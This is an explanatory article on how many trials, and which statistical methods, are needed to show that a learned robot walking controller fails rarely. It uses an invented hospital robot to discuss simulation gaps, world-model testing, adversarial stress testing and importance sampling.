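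Koopman has more recently argued that developers will never catch every rare case and should ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Driverless taxis already rely on remote staff when the software has low confidence. This works only if the software detects that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A remote assistant may also need tens of seconds to understand what is going on, which is fast enough for a hospital robot stuck behind a bed but too slow for one that is slipping.

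Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest another possible argument for safety, in which developers monitor unusual events closely and respond to near misses before a similar case causes harm. Each type of event may then be rare enough that the first warning usually comes without an injury. They note that this argument must account for rare cases that occur together. For instance, a power cut could leave all the hospital's robots in dark corridors full of stopped beds at once, before anyone has had a near miss to learn from.

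## How many trials without a failure are enough?

Once testers know which situations to test, they have to decide how many trials to run in each. One successful trial is weak evidence that the robot will avoid a failure that depends partly on chance, but testers can use repeated trials to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the hospital robot fails a trial with probability p, and no trial affects another. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose a small probability a of being misled by luck, usually 5 percent, and run enough trials that

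(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a, or n ≥ ln a / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 percent, this gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, so the testers need 299 trials. If the robot passes them all, they can claim with 95 percent confidence (1 − a) that its failure rate is below 1 percent. For a rate of 0.1 percent, they need 2,995 trials.

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when the failure rate p is small, n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence raises the number of trials needed to support a failure rate below 1 percent only from 299 to 459, but a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

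Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a confidence of 95 percent describes how hard the test is for an unreliable system to pass. A robot with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would pass all 299 trials at most 5 percent of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

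Good robots can also fail this test. A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, yet it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a robot would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5,800.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and take place under the same conditions. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) advises testers to fix the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first trial. Its example of changing conditions is a sunset that alters the lighting between trials. In the hospital, a damp floor may dry out during the afternoon, and 299 crossings of one ramp provide little evidence about the other ramps.

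The manufacturer also cannot count each of the network's 50 commands per second as a trial. Salako and Muhammad point out that a driving system's successive decisions may depend on each other, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026).

### When some trials fail

Testers can still put limits on the failure rate if the robot fails a few times. The standard method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. For k failures in n trials, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5 percent. The lower end is the rate at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5 percent. With 2 failures in 299 trials, the observed rate is 0.67 percent and the interval runs from 0.08 to 2.4 percent.

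For a release decision only the upper end matters, so testers can put the whole 5 percent there. This gives an upper limit of 2.1 percent in the same example, and the following numbers of trials for a claim of less than 1 percent:

| Failures | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The testers have to choose a row in advance. If they plan 299 trials but extend the series to 473 after one failure, a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 percent. If they would also extend it to 628 after a second failure, the probability rises to 9.3 percent. Testing new versions until one passes has a similar effect.

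### Two hundred situations

Suppose the hospital divides the robot's surroundings into 200 cells, such as "damp ramp, person nearby". If it wants the 1 percent limit in every cell, it needs 200 × 299 = 59,800 trials without a failure. At four minutes each, the trials would take one robot 166 days of nonstop testing.

If the failure rate were 1 percent in each of the 200 cells, about ten cells would still pass by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent among the 200 claims, which leaves 0.025 percent for each. Every cell then needs 826 trials, and the total rises to 165,200.

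The hospital doesn't always need this correction. If it releases the robot only when all 200 cells pass, a robot with one unsafe cell must complete that cell's 299 trials without a failure, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. But this rule also rejects good robots. A robot that fails on average once in 10,000 trials would complete all 59,800 without a failure in only about 1 attempt in 400.

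Other corrections can require fewer trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several robot controllers by comparing them in pairs. Instead of dividing the permitted error equally, it reassigns each settled comparison's share to the comparisons still open. In the simplest version of this idea, testers fix an order in advance and use the full 5 percent for each claim until one fails. The hospital could start with its most common cells, run 299 trials in each, and stop making claims at the first failure. The chance of making any false claim would stay at or below 5 percent.

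Pooling the cells is much cheaper. If the testers draw trials at random from the operational profile, 299 passes in total support an overall failure rate below 1 percent. This overall rate is a weighted average:

overall failure rate = (share of use in cell 1 × failure rate in cell 1) + (share of use in cell 2 × failure rate in cell 2) + …

An overall failure rate can hide a dangerous cell. Suppose that 3 percent of the robot's trials are on damp floors, and that it falls in a fifth of those trials but never elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 0.6 percent, so the claim of less than 1 percent is true, and the robot has a 17 percent chance of passing all 299 trials. Only about nine of those trials would be on damp floors, and nine passes support only the claim that the failure rate there is below 28 percent. Testers could apply the overall figure to each cell only by assuming that every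 cell has the same failure rate, which is a weaker form of the uniformity hypothesis.

Spreading trials evenly over the cells, by contrast, is an inefficient way to bound the overall failure rate. If one cell makes up 30 percent of real use, the 59,800 passes support only the claim that the overall rate is below about 0.3 percent, because the rate in that cell could be close to 1 percent. About 1,000 passes drawn from the profile would support the same claim. The hospital might therefore run one series drawn from the profile to estimate the overall failure rate, and a separate series in each of the few cells where a failure would do most harm.

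### What robotics papers can claim from their trials

Published tests of learned controllers use far fewer trials than this. Vincent and colleagues report that papers on cloned controllers, which learn by copying human demonstrations, commonly use fewer than 50 trials. Badithela and colleagues put the usual number for robot controllers at 20 to 30. Even if every trial succeeded, 20 trials would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 14 percent, and 50 trials the claim that it is below 5.8 percent.

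The Clopper-Pearson limit is slightly too cautious, because the number of successes is always whole and the limit can only move in jumps. To get as much as possible out of so few trials, Vincent's team adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes before calculating the limit. The confidence is then exactly 95 percent, instead of at least 95 percent, but two testers with the same results can get slightly different limits.

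The researchers tried this on a robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. In its training, there was nothing else on the table. They added other objects and ran 50 trials in each of two settings:

| Objects added | Successes | Lower limit on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of them red | 4 of 50 | 3.5% |
| None of them red | 38 of 50 | 64.1% |

If a user needs a success rate of 60 percent, the second result is good enough and the first is not. The observed rate in the second setting was 76 percent, and 12 percentage points of that could have been luck, which leaves 64 percent. A limit applies only to the conditions of the trials. For example, a tester who had tried only the second setting would not have found the problem with red objects.

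The method was checked in simulation on five tasks, with 100 limits calculated for each task and 40 trials used for each limit. The limits held in 90 to 97 percent of cases, close to the intended 95 percent.

The team also sets limits for graded results, such as how far the robot's body tilted. The limit covers the whole distribution of results, so testers can see how often any given tilt might occur. When dangerous results are rare, this takes more trials than counting them does. With 299 trials, a standard version of the method adds about 7 percentage points to every observed frequency, so it can't show that a dangerous tilt happens less than 1 percent of the time, while counting such tilts can.

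### Stopping early

With a fixed number of trials, testers have to finish the series even when the answer is obvious halfway through. Sequential tests let them check the results after every trial and stop when the evidence is strong enough. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced STEP, a sequential test for pass-or-fail comparisons of two controllers. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to trials scored with partial credit, using a test called N-SCORE.

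N-SCORE works like a series of bets that the new controller is better than the old one. The evidence starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies it by

1 + stake × (new controller's score − old controller's score)

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the method sets the stake, also between 0 and 1, before each pair of trials. With a stake of 0.5, the evidence grows by half when only the new controller succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and stays the same when they tie. The tester stops and declares the new controller better when the evidence reaches 1 divided by the allowed error rate, which is 20 for an error rate of 5 percent. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. If the new controller is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks.

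Snyder and colleagues applied the tests to existing results for ten tasks, five in simulation and five on real robots. They compared a controller with broad prior training to one trained from scratch for the task. The table shows the total number of trials needed, counting the full number wherever a test reached no decision.

| | Fixed number | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, pass or fail | N-SCORE, partial credit |
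|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 388 | 286 |

The paper's headline reduction in trials, up to 70 percent, comes from simulation with partial credit. On real robots the reduction was 43 percent, and with pass-or-fail results it was about a quarter. Partial credit also measures progress rather than how often the robot fails, so a robot that gets further along the corridor before it falls earns a higher score but may fall just as often. Badithela and colleagues report that ranking several controllers on real robots took up to 50 percent fewer trials with their method than with earlier methods that have the same guarantee.

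These tests show which controller is better, but the hospital needs to know whether one controller is good enough. It can use the same kind of bet against a fixed failure rate of 1 percent. Each pass could multiply the evidence by 1.005, and each failure could halve it. If the true failure rate is 1 percent or higher, the evidence again doesn't grow on average. Without failures, the evidence reaches 20 after 601 trials, and each failure adds about 139 passes to that number. This flexibility requires more trials, since a series of fixed length needs only 299.

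No valid test can approve the robot in fewer than 299 trials, because a robot with a failure rate of 1 percent passes 298 trials in a row slightly more than 5 percent of the time. Early stopping therefore saves the hospital the most trials when the robot is bad, since the testers can stop once failures accumulate.

### Failures too rare to demonstrate

Showing that failures are very rare can take an impractical number of trials. The limits in this table are invented, and the times assume one robot walking day and night at four minutes per trial.

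| Event | Highest acceptable rate | Passes needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot gets stuck | 1 in 100 | 299 | 20 hours |
| Robot falls | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 days |
| Robot knocks someone over | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 2.3 years |
| Robot seriously injures someone | 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 228 years |

Engineers faced this problem long before learned controllers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once every 10 billion hours or so, so observing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

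Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They did this for six programs and estimated that finding the last fault they needed to fix would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The other is to run the tests faster than real time. This could work for a system that receives one input a day, but a flight controller handles ten or more per second, and the hospital robot's network handles 50.

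Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing:

chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

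Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time between failures after 40 repairs, and 70 times after 130.

For cars, the best-known figures come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and how long that would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

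| Claim about the cars, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if no one dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row is the zero-failure bound with miles in place of trials. The last row is much higher because it allows for deaths during the test and requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if the cars really are 20 percent safer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone can't establish safety before release. Their argument is weaker for more frequent events. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and the same 100 cars could do that in two months.

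These results limit claims about rare failures, but they don't rule out measuring reliability in general. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. The lowest failure rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Cheaper computers have made far more simulated testing possible, but doubts about the simulator and the oracle then matter more than the number of trials.

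### Counting earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound assumes no prior knowledge of the robot. The manufacturer may already have good reasons to expect few failures, and Bayesian statistics can combine these with the trial results. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, and updates those probabilities with the results. Few people could justify every probability in the prior, and when the trials produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on these choices.

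Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only the lowest possible failure rate and how confident they are that the actual rate meets an ambitious goal. Many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If testing produces no failures, that prior allows only two failure rates, one exactly at the goal and one just above the limit that the robot has to meet.

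Suppose the hospital wants to be 95 percent sure that the robot falls in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, and the manufacturer's goal was 1 in 10,000. The formula then gives these numbers:

| Prior confidence that the robot meets the goal | Trials needed without a fall |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

With a prior confidence of 90 percent, the hospital needs 830 trials instead of 2,995. With 95 percent it needs none, because it has assumed what it wanted to show. The saving also depends on having no falls. If the lowest possible rate is one in a million, a single fall in the 830 trials reduces the confidence from 95 to about 2 percent in the worst case. The assessor hasn't said how the 90 percent is spread over the rates below the goal, so all of it could be at one in a million, where a fall would be extremely unlikely.

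*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the test distance for driverless cars to a feasible level. Zhao and colleagues are more guarded, finding that the method supports sound arguments for some targets but that others remain too strict to verify in practice.

The answer then depends on where the prior comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed the same checks and finding what share of them later proved safe in long use. For an observer who knows only that all n earlier projects succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance that the next one will succeed as (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90 percent, the manufacturer would need eight earlier robots that all met the goal, and a good argument that the new one is similar. A network with a new design or new training data may not be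 similar enough.

A safety monitor offers a better basis for prior confidence because it can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. For example, it could be a small program that makes the robot crouch when its body tilts too far. Engineers can sometimes argue that such a program has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out that argument for driving software, because the software relies on imperfect machine learning. The hospital could therefore put its prior confidence in the monitor and treat the walking network as unproven. That confidence would cover only the failures the monitor can prevent, and a robot that is already slipping may fall before it can crouch.

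Even careful analyses can produce too much confidence. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong, and doesn't attribute this to bad faith. An assessor who has seen such analyses fail should lower the prior accordingly, and the table shows how quickly the required number of trials rises as the prior falls.

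The test records also need to give the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor in a driverless car that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. They found that records which list failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the hospital robot, the log should distinguish a needless stop in an empty corridor from a failure to stop for a patient, starting with the first trial.

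## Can simulated trials count as evidence about the real robot?

Simulation makes very large numbers of trials possible. Showing that the hospital robot almost never knocks anyone over takes about 300,000 trials, or 2.3 years on one real robot. A computer that simulates 4,096 copies of it at normal speed would finish in about five hours, without putting anyone at risk of injury. But these trials test the simulated robot, so their value as evidence about the real one depends on the simulation gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and in the world.

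### Shared blind spots

Testing a controller in the simulator that trained it can't show how it handles conditions the simulator leaves out, whether these are objects such as loose cables or values of physical properties such as friction. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a running controller for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in a simulator that varied the static friction between foot and ground from 0.3 to 1.0. If the hospital robot's developers used this range for both training and testing, neither would include a soapy floor with a friction of 0.15 (an invented figure).

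Testers can close this gap by widening the range in their tests, but missing physics is harder to handle. If the simulator treats every floor as rigid, no friction setting will reproduce a soft mat that the robot's feet sink into. Miller and colleagues' simulator left out the limits of Spot's power supply, and the real robot's legs swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones. More trials in that simulator could not have revealed the difference, and a second simulator might have done so only if its designers had modelled the power supply.

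The same problem affects robots that rely on cameras. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, published in July 2026, warns that good results in the simulated environment used for training show only that the network memorised the setup. This is a little too strong, because the test runs can start from new positions. But they can't show how the robot copes with images that look different from those used in training.

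A few real trials outside the training conditions are valuable. Miller and colleagues ran Spot over plexiglass covered with soap and water, where it recovered from slips and once stayed upright after a knee hit the ground. This demonstration doesn't provide a failure rate, but it tested the controller on a real slippery surface instead of a simulator's simplified version.

### Measuring the gap

The gap between the real and the simulated robot is hard to measure by giving both the same commands and comparing their movements moment by moment, because small differences add up and the two soon drift apart. Restarting the simulation from the real robot's state at each step would avoid the drift, but that requires measurements the sensors don't provide, such as the exact height of the body.

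Miller and colleagues instead compared all the data from a run at once, ignoring when each value occurred. They gave Spot four sequences of commands: running at up to 4 m/s, moving in six directions at moderate speed, random commands, and commands from a user. The real robot performed each sequence five times, and several simulated robots performed the same ones. The researchers then calculated the distance between the real and simulated sets of joint positions, joint speeds and network outputs.

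One of the two measures was the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that turns one set of values into the other. Suppose the hospital robot's knee angles are 40, 50, 60 and 70 degrees in reality and 42, 53, 61 and 74 in simulation. The differences are 2, 3, 1 and 4 degrees, so the distance is 2.5 degrees. The other measure, maximum mean discrepancy, maps the data into a space with more dimensions and compares the averages there.

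An algorithm then adjusted eight settings of the simulator, such as joint friction and motor limits, to reduce the distances. After retraining in the adjusted simulator, the controller's top speed on the real robot rose from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. The distances helped improve the simulator, but a small distance doesn't show that the simulated robot falls as often as the real one.

One reason is that falls take up very little of the data. Suppose the real hospital robot falls once in 1,000 four-minute trials, and for one second its knee is 60 degrees away from any normal angle. If a simulator in which the robot never falls matched everything else perfectly, the distance for the knee would be at most 60/240,000, or 0.00025 degrees. The measure also ignores the order of events, so a recording of joint angles alone has a distance of zero from the same recording played backwards.

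A small distance also applies only to the floors, commands and controller that produced the data. A new controller may take the robot through states where the simulator is less accurate. Because the algorithm chose the settings that best fit these recordings, testers need new recordings to judge the result fairly.

Testers can also compare simulated and real success rates directly. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) did this for robot arms that pack soft toys and thread rope. The correlation between the two rates became stable when the simulated runs covered 200 random starting states. A simulator may therefore predict the average success rate well even if it often gets individual trials wrong.

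### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

If testers repeat some of the simulated trials on the real robot, they can estimate the simulator's error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version of this SureSim. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements:

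estimated success rate = success rate in all simulated trials + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials

Suppose the hospital robot passes 95 percent of 2,000 simulated trials. The testers pick 100 of these at random and repeat them on the real robot. It passes 93, compared with 98 of the same 100 in simulation. The estimated pass rate for the real robot is 95 + (93 − 98) = 90 percent. The real trials alone would have given 93 percent, but the simulation shows that these 100 trials were easier than average.

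Whether this makes the estimate more precise depends on whether the simulated failures occur in the same trials as the real ones. In the example, the robot failed seven real trials and two simulated ones. With these same success rates, the simulator can either help or hurt. If both simulated failures are among the seven, the results differ in five pairs. The variance of the differences is then 0.048, compared with 0.065 for the real results alone, and the testers need roughly a quarter fewer real trials for the same precision. If neither is among the seven, the results differ in nine pairs and the variance rises to 0.088, so using the simulator makes the estimate less precise.

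The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for the resulting confidence interval to be valid. However, the method has other requirements:

- The conditions must be a random sample of those the robot will meet.
- The testers must choose at random which of them to repeat on the real robot.
- They must be able to recreate each real set-up in the simulator.
- The scores must have fixed limits, such as 0 and 1.

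Badithela and colleagues could meet the first requirement only approximately. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, for a robot arm to pick up, and took the extra simulated objects from an existing library. They used 60 real objects at a time and compared the width of their 90 percent confidence intervals with the width of intervals from real trials alone.

| Controller | Correlation between paired results | Real trials saved |
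|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The only difference between the last two rows is that the researchers left the hardest starting position out of one of them. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was harder, but it couldn't predict the smaller differences among the rest. The hospital may have the same problem, because a good walking controller passes nearly all its trials, so there are few differences to predict.

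To get even moderate correlations, the researchers had to compare each real run with the average of 20 simulated runs that started within a two-centimetre square around the same point, because a single simulated run is a poor predictor of a single real one. Adding more simulated trials eventually stopped helping because the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of pairs.

A very accurate simulator can reduce the number of real trials needed by much more. *Sim2Val* (2025) used a related method for driverless cars, with a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle at junctions, 138 paired samples gave as precise an estimate as 807 real samples alone. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, far higher than Badithela and colleagues found with their robot arm. They also caution that the intervals from such methods can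 be too narrow when there are few real trials.

### Using the simulator only to place bets

Recreating each real trial in a simulator can be difficult or impossible. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, avoid this by using simulators only to decide how much to bet, in a method similar to the betting tests for comparing two controllers. Here the tester bets against each possible success rate, and every real trial multiplies the evidence against that rate by

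1 + stake × (result − possible success rate)

The tester can again rule out a rate, with 95 percent confidence, once the evidence reaches 20. Suppose the simulators predict a success rate of 95 percent, and the tester wants to rule out 50 percent. The formula for the stake gives 1.8, so each pass multiplies the evidence by 1.9 and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. Five passes in a row are enough. If the simulators are wrong and the robot succeeds half the time, the average multiplier is 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. The interval therefore stays valid even when the simulators are bad, though it can be wider.

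In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), Chen and Weng report intervals about 52 percent narrower on average than those from other methods, and about 32 percent narrower with 30 or fewer real trials.

Neither SureSim nor the betting method reduces the 299 real trials that the hospital needs to show a failure rate below 1 percent. Both methods remain valid even when the simulator is useless, and in that case the testers have only the real trials as evidence. The methods can reduce the number of real trials needed to estimate a moderate success rate, but not the number needed to show that failures are rare.

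To use fewer than 299 real trials, the hospital has to assume something about the simulator. Chen and Weng describe an earlier approach that sets an upper limit on the simulation gap in advance. If the hospital assumed that the real failure rate is at most half a percentage point above the simulated one, enough faultless simulated trials would support an upper limit of just over 0.5 percent on the real rate. That limit would depend on the assumption, which a few dozen real trials couldn't confirm.

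### Testing inside a learned video model

Building a simulator for every room and object is slow, so researchers have begun to test controllers inside world models, which are networks that predict what the cameras will see after each action. The controller responds to the generated images and the model generates the next ones, repeating until the trial ends. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the labor of real testing as one reason for the interest, reporting that 2,500 real trials of a single general-purpose controller took 100 hours of human work.

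In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo to simulate robot trials and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked eight versions of a controller accurately. It also predicted that an unfamiliar object would harm performance more than a new background, and that extra objects on the table would matter least. But its success rates were consistently lower than the real ones, each simulated trial lasted only eight seconds, and in one of them an object appeared spontaneously.

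Several studies report strong agreement between simulated and real results. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, based on 20 real and 50 generated trials per controller. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 for six controllers in 90 matched sessions. However, the second study gave the model the actions recorded in the real sessions, so the controllers never had to respond to generated images. The recorded actions may also reveal the outcome to the model, for example when the arm goes back to retry a missed grasp.

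*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested five controllers on 20 tasks by having them respond to images generated by seven world models, then compared the results with those from a conventional simulator. Within each task, the best world model's results had an average correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, and the other models' averages were between −0.31 and 0.26. A second run of the simulator had a correlation of 0.94 with the first, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

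| World-model test | Controllers | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | one, under several kinds of change | real robot | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | several, of varied quality | real robot | 0.88 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | six, with recorded actions | real robot | 0.98 |
| Zhang and colleagues, best of seven models | five per task | conventional simulator | 0.60 |

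Predictions can also correlate highly with real results and still be far off. If three controllers succeed in 70, 80 and 90 percent of real trials and a world model predicts 50, 60 and 70 percent, the correlation is 1, even though every prediction is 20 points too low. A high correlation is easier to achieve when the controllers' success rates differ widely. The hospital would need to distinguish a robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time from one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, and none of these studies shows that a world model can do this.

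World models are least reliable about failures, which matter most for safety. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models tended to show a task as completed after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Its model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a conventional simulator with supplied actions. Zhang and colleagues also tested world models on pairs of similar scenes in which a small change made a controller much less successful, and the models understated the drop in 95 percent of comparisons. When a bottle was turned a further 20 degrees, one controller's success rate fell from 100 percent to zero, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement.

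A simulated trial can look realistic and still be a poor test. Ma and colleagues studied 324,000 short generated segments, joined into longer trials, and found that following the robot's actions accurately over a long time mattered more than visual quality. Generating images in fewer steps saves computing time but can also change the result. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked two controllers in the wrong order when they used only two steps. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), adds that a model that ranks familiar controllers well may misjudge a new one, which could enter unfamiliar states or benefit from the model's errors.

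World models are already useful for finding possible dangers. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into scenes, and in simulation their robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. They then reproduced both failures on the real robot with props. For the hospital's walking network, a physics simulator is still better, because walking depends on forces at the feet that camera images don't show.

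### Searching for failures

Most random trials test conditions that the robot handles easily. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) instead uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make the tested system fail. The adversary chooses disturbances in the simulator, which for the hospital robot could be pushes or sensor errors. It earns reward for causing a failure, and more reward if the disturbances are likely in reality. The goal is to find the most likely way for the system to fail, and the method needs no access to the controller's internals.

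In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an adversary to attack walking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot similar to the invented one. The adversary could give awkward speed commands, falsify the robot's tilt readings, and push it. The researchers limited the size of these disturbances and made them change smoothly, as real sensor errors do. The adversary made even a controller that had performed well in an underground robotics competition fall on flat ground. Shi and colleagues argue that random disturbances are not enough to find such weaknesses, because a sequence that causes a fall is too unlikely to occur by chance.

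They also showed that repairing one weakness can leave another. In a simple example, the adversary learned to make a walking robot fall by pushing it sideways, but could push in only one direction. The researchers retrained the controller against these pushes, then trained a new adversary that could push in both directions. The new adversary made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing the other way.

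An adversary can also find the same kind of failure repeatedly. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, used an adversary to test how a mobile robot avoids collisions. It found flaws effectively, but its tests were sometimes too similar, and it sometimes earned reward in ways the testers had not intended. No adversary can find a failure that depends on physics missing from the simulator.

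### From searched tests to a failure rate

If an adversary makes the hospital robot fall in 800 of 1,000 tests, the robot's failure rate is not 80 percent. The adversary chose those tests because they were difficult. Testers can recover the failure rate only if they know how much more often each condition occurred in the tests than it does in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight:

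weight = probability of the test's conditions in real use / their probability in the tests

failure rate = sum of the weights of all failed tests / number of tests

Suppose 1 percent of the robot's trials in real use take place on soapy floors, but the testers run half of their 1,000 simulated trials there. All figures are invented.

| Floor | Share of real use | Trials | Weight | Falls | Weighted falls |
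|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soapy | 1% | 500 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 |
| All others | 99% | 500 | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |

The robot fell in 10 percent of the tests, but its estimated failure rate in real use is 0.2 percent. If the testers had drawn 1,000 trials from real use, they would have expected two falls and had a 14 percent chance of seeing none. The 100 falls they saw give a much more precise estimate from the same number of trials.

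The method becomes unreliable if failures also occur in conditions the testers rarely tried. One fall on an ordinary floor has a weight of 1.98, nearly as much as all 100 falls on soapy floors, so it would double the estimate to 0.4 percent. If the testers had run every trial on a soapy floor, they would have no information about the other floors, and weighting the results could not supply it.

Long trials cause a more severe problem, because the weights of successive events multiply. Suppose someone has a 1 percent chance of bumping into the robot in each second of a four-minute trial, and an adversary raises this to 10 percent. A typical trial then has 24 bumps and a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵. A trial with two bumps, which is normal in real use, has a weight of about 70 million, but the adversary would produce one only about once in 270 million trials. An estimate of the fall rate from a few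 thousand trials would therefore almost certainly be close to zero, however often the robot really falls.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the ideal way to estimate a failure rate: test only conditions that lead to failure, in proportion to how often they occur in real use. A small sample would then give the exact rate. But testers would have to know that rate, and where all the failures are, before they started. In practice, they try to approximate this ideal from the failures they find, so they need to find many.

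*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) trains a simpler model to predict where failures occur. For systems with two variables, it evaluates this model on a grid of 500 by 500 points. With eight variables, a grid with 500 points per variable would have about 4 × 10²¹ points. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) address long trials by letting the choice of disturbance depend on the system's current state. Their estimates for four systems were more accurate than those from plain random testing or earlier importance sampling methods.

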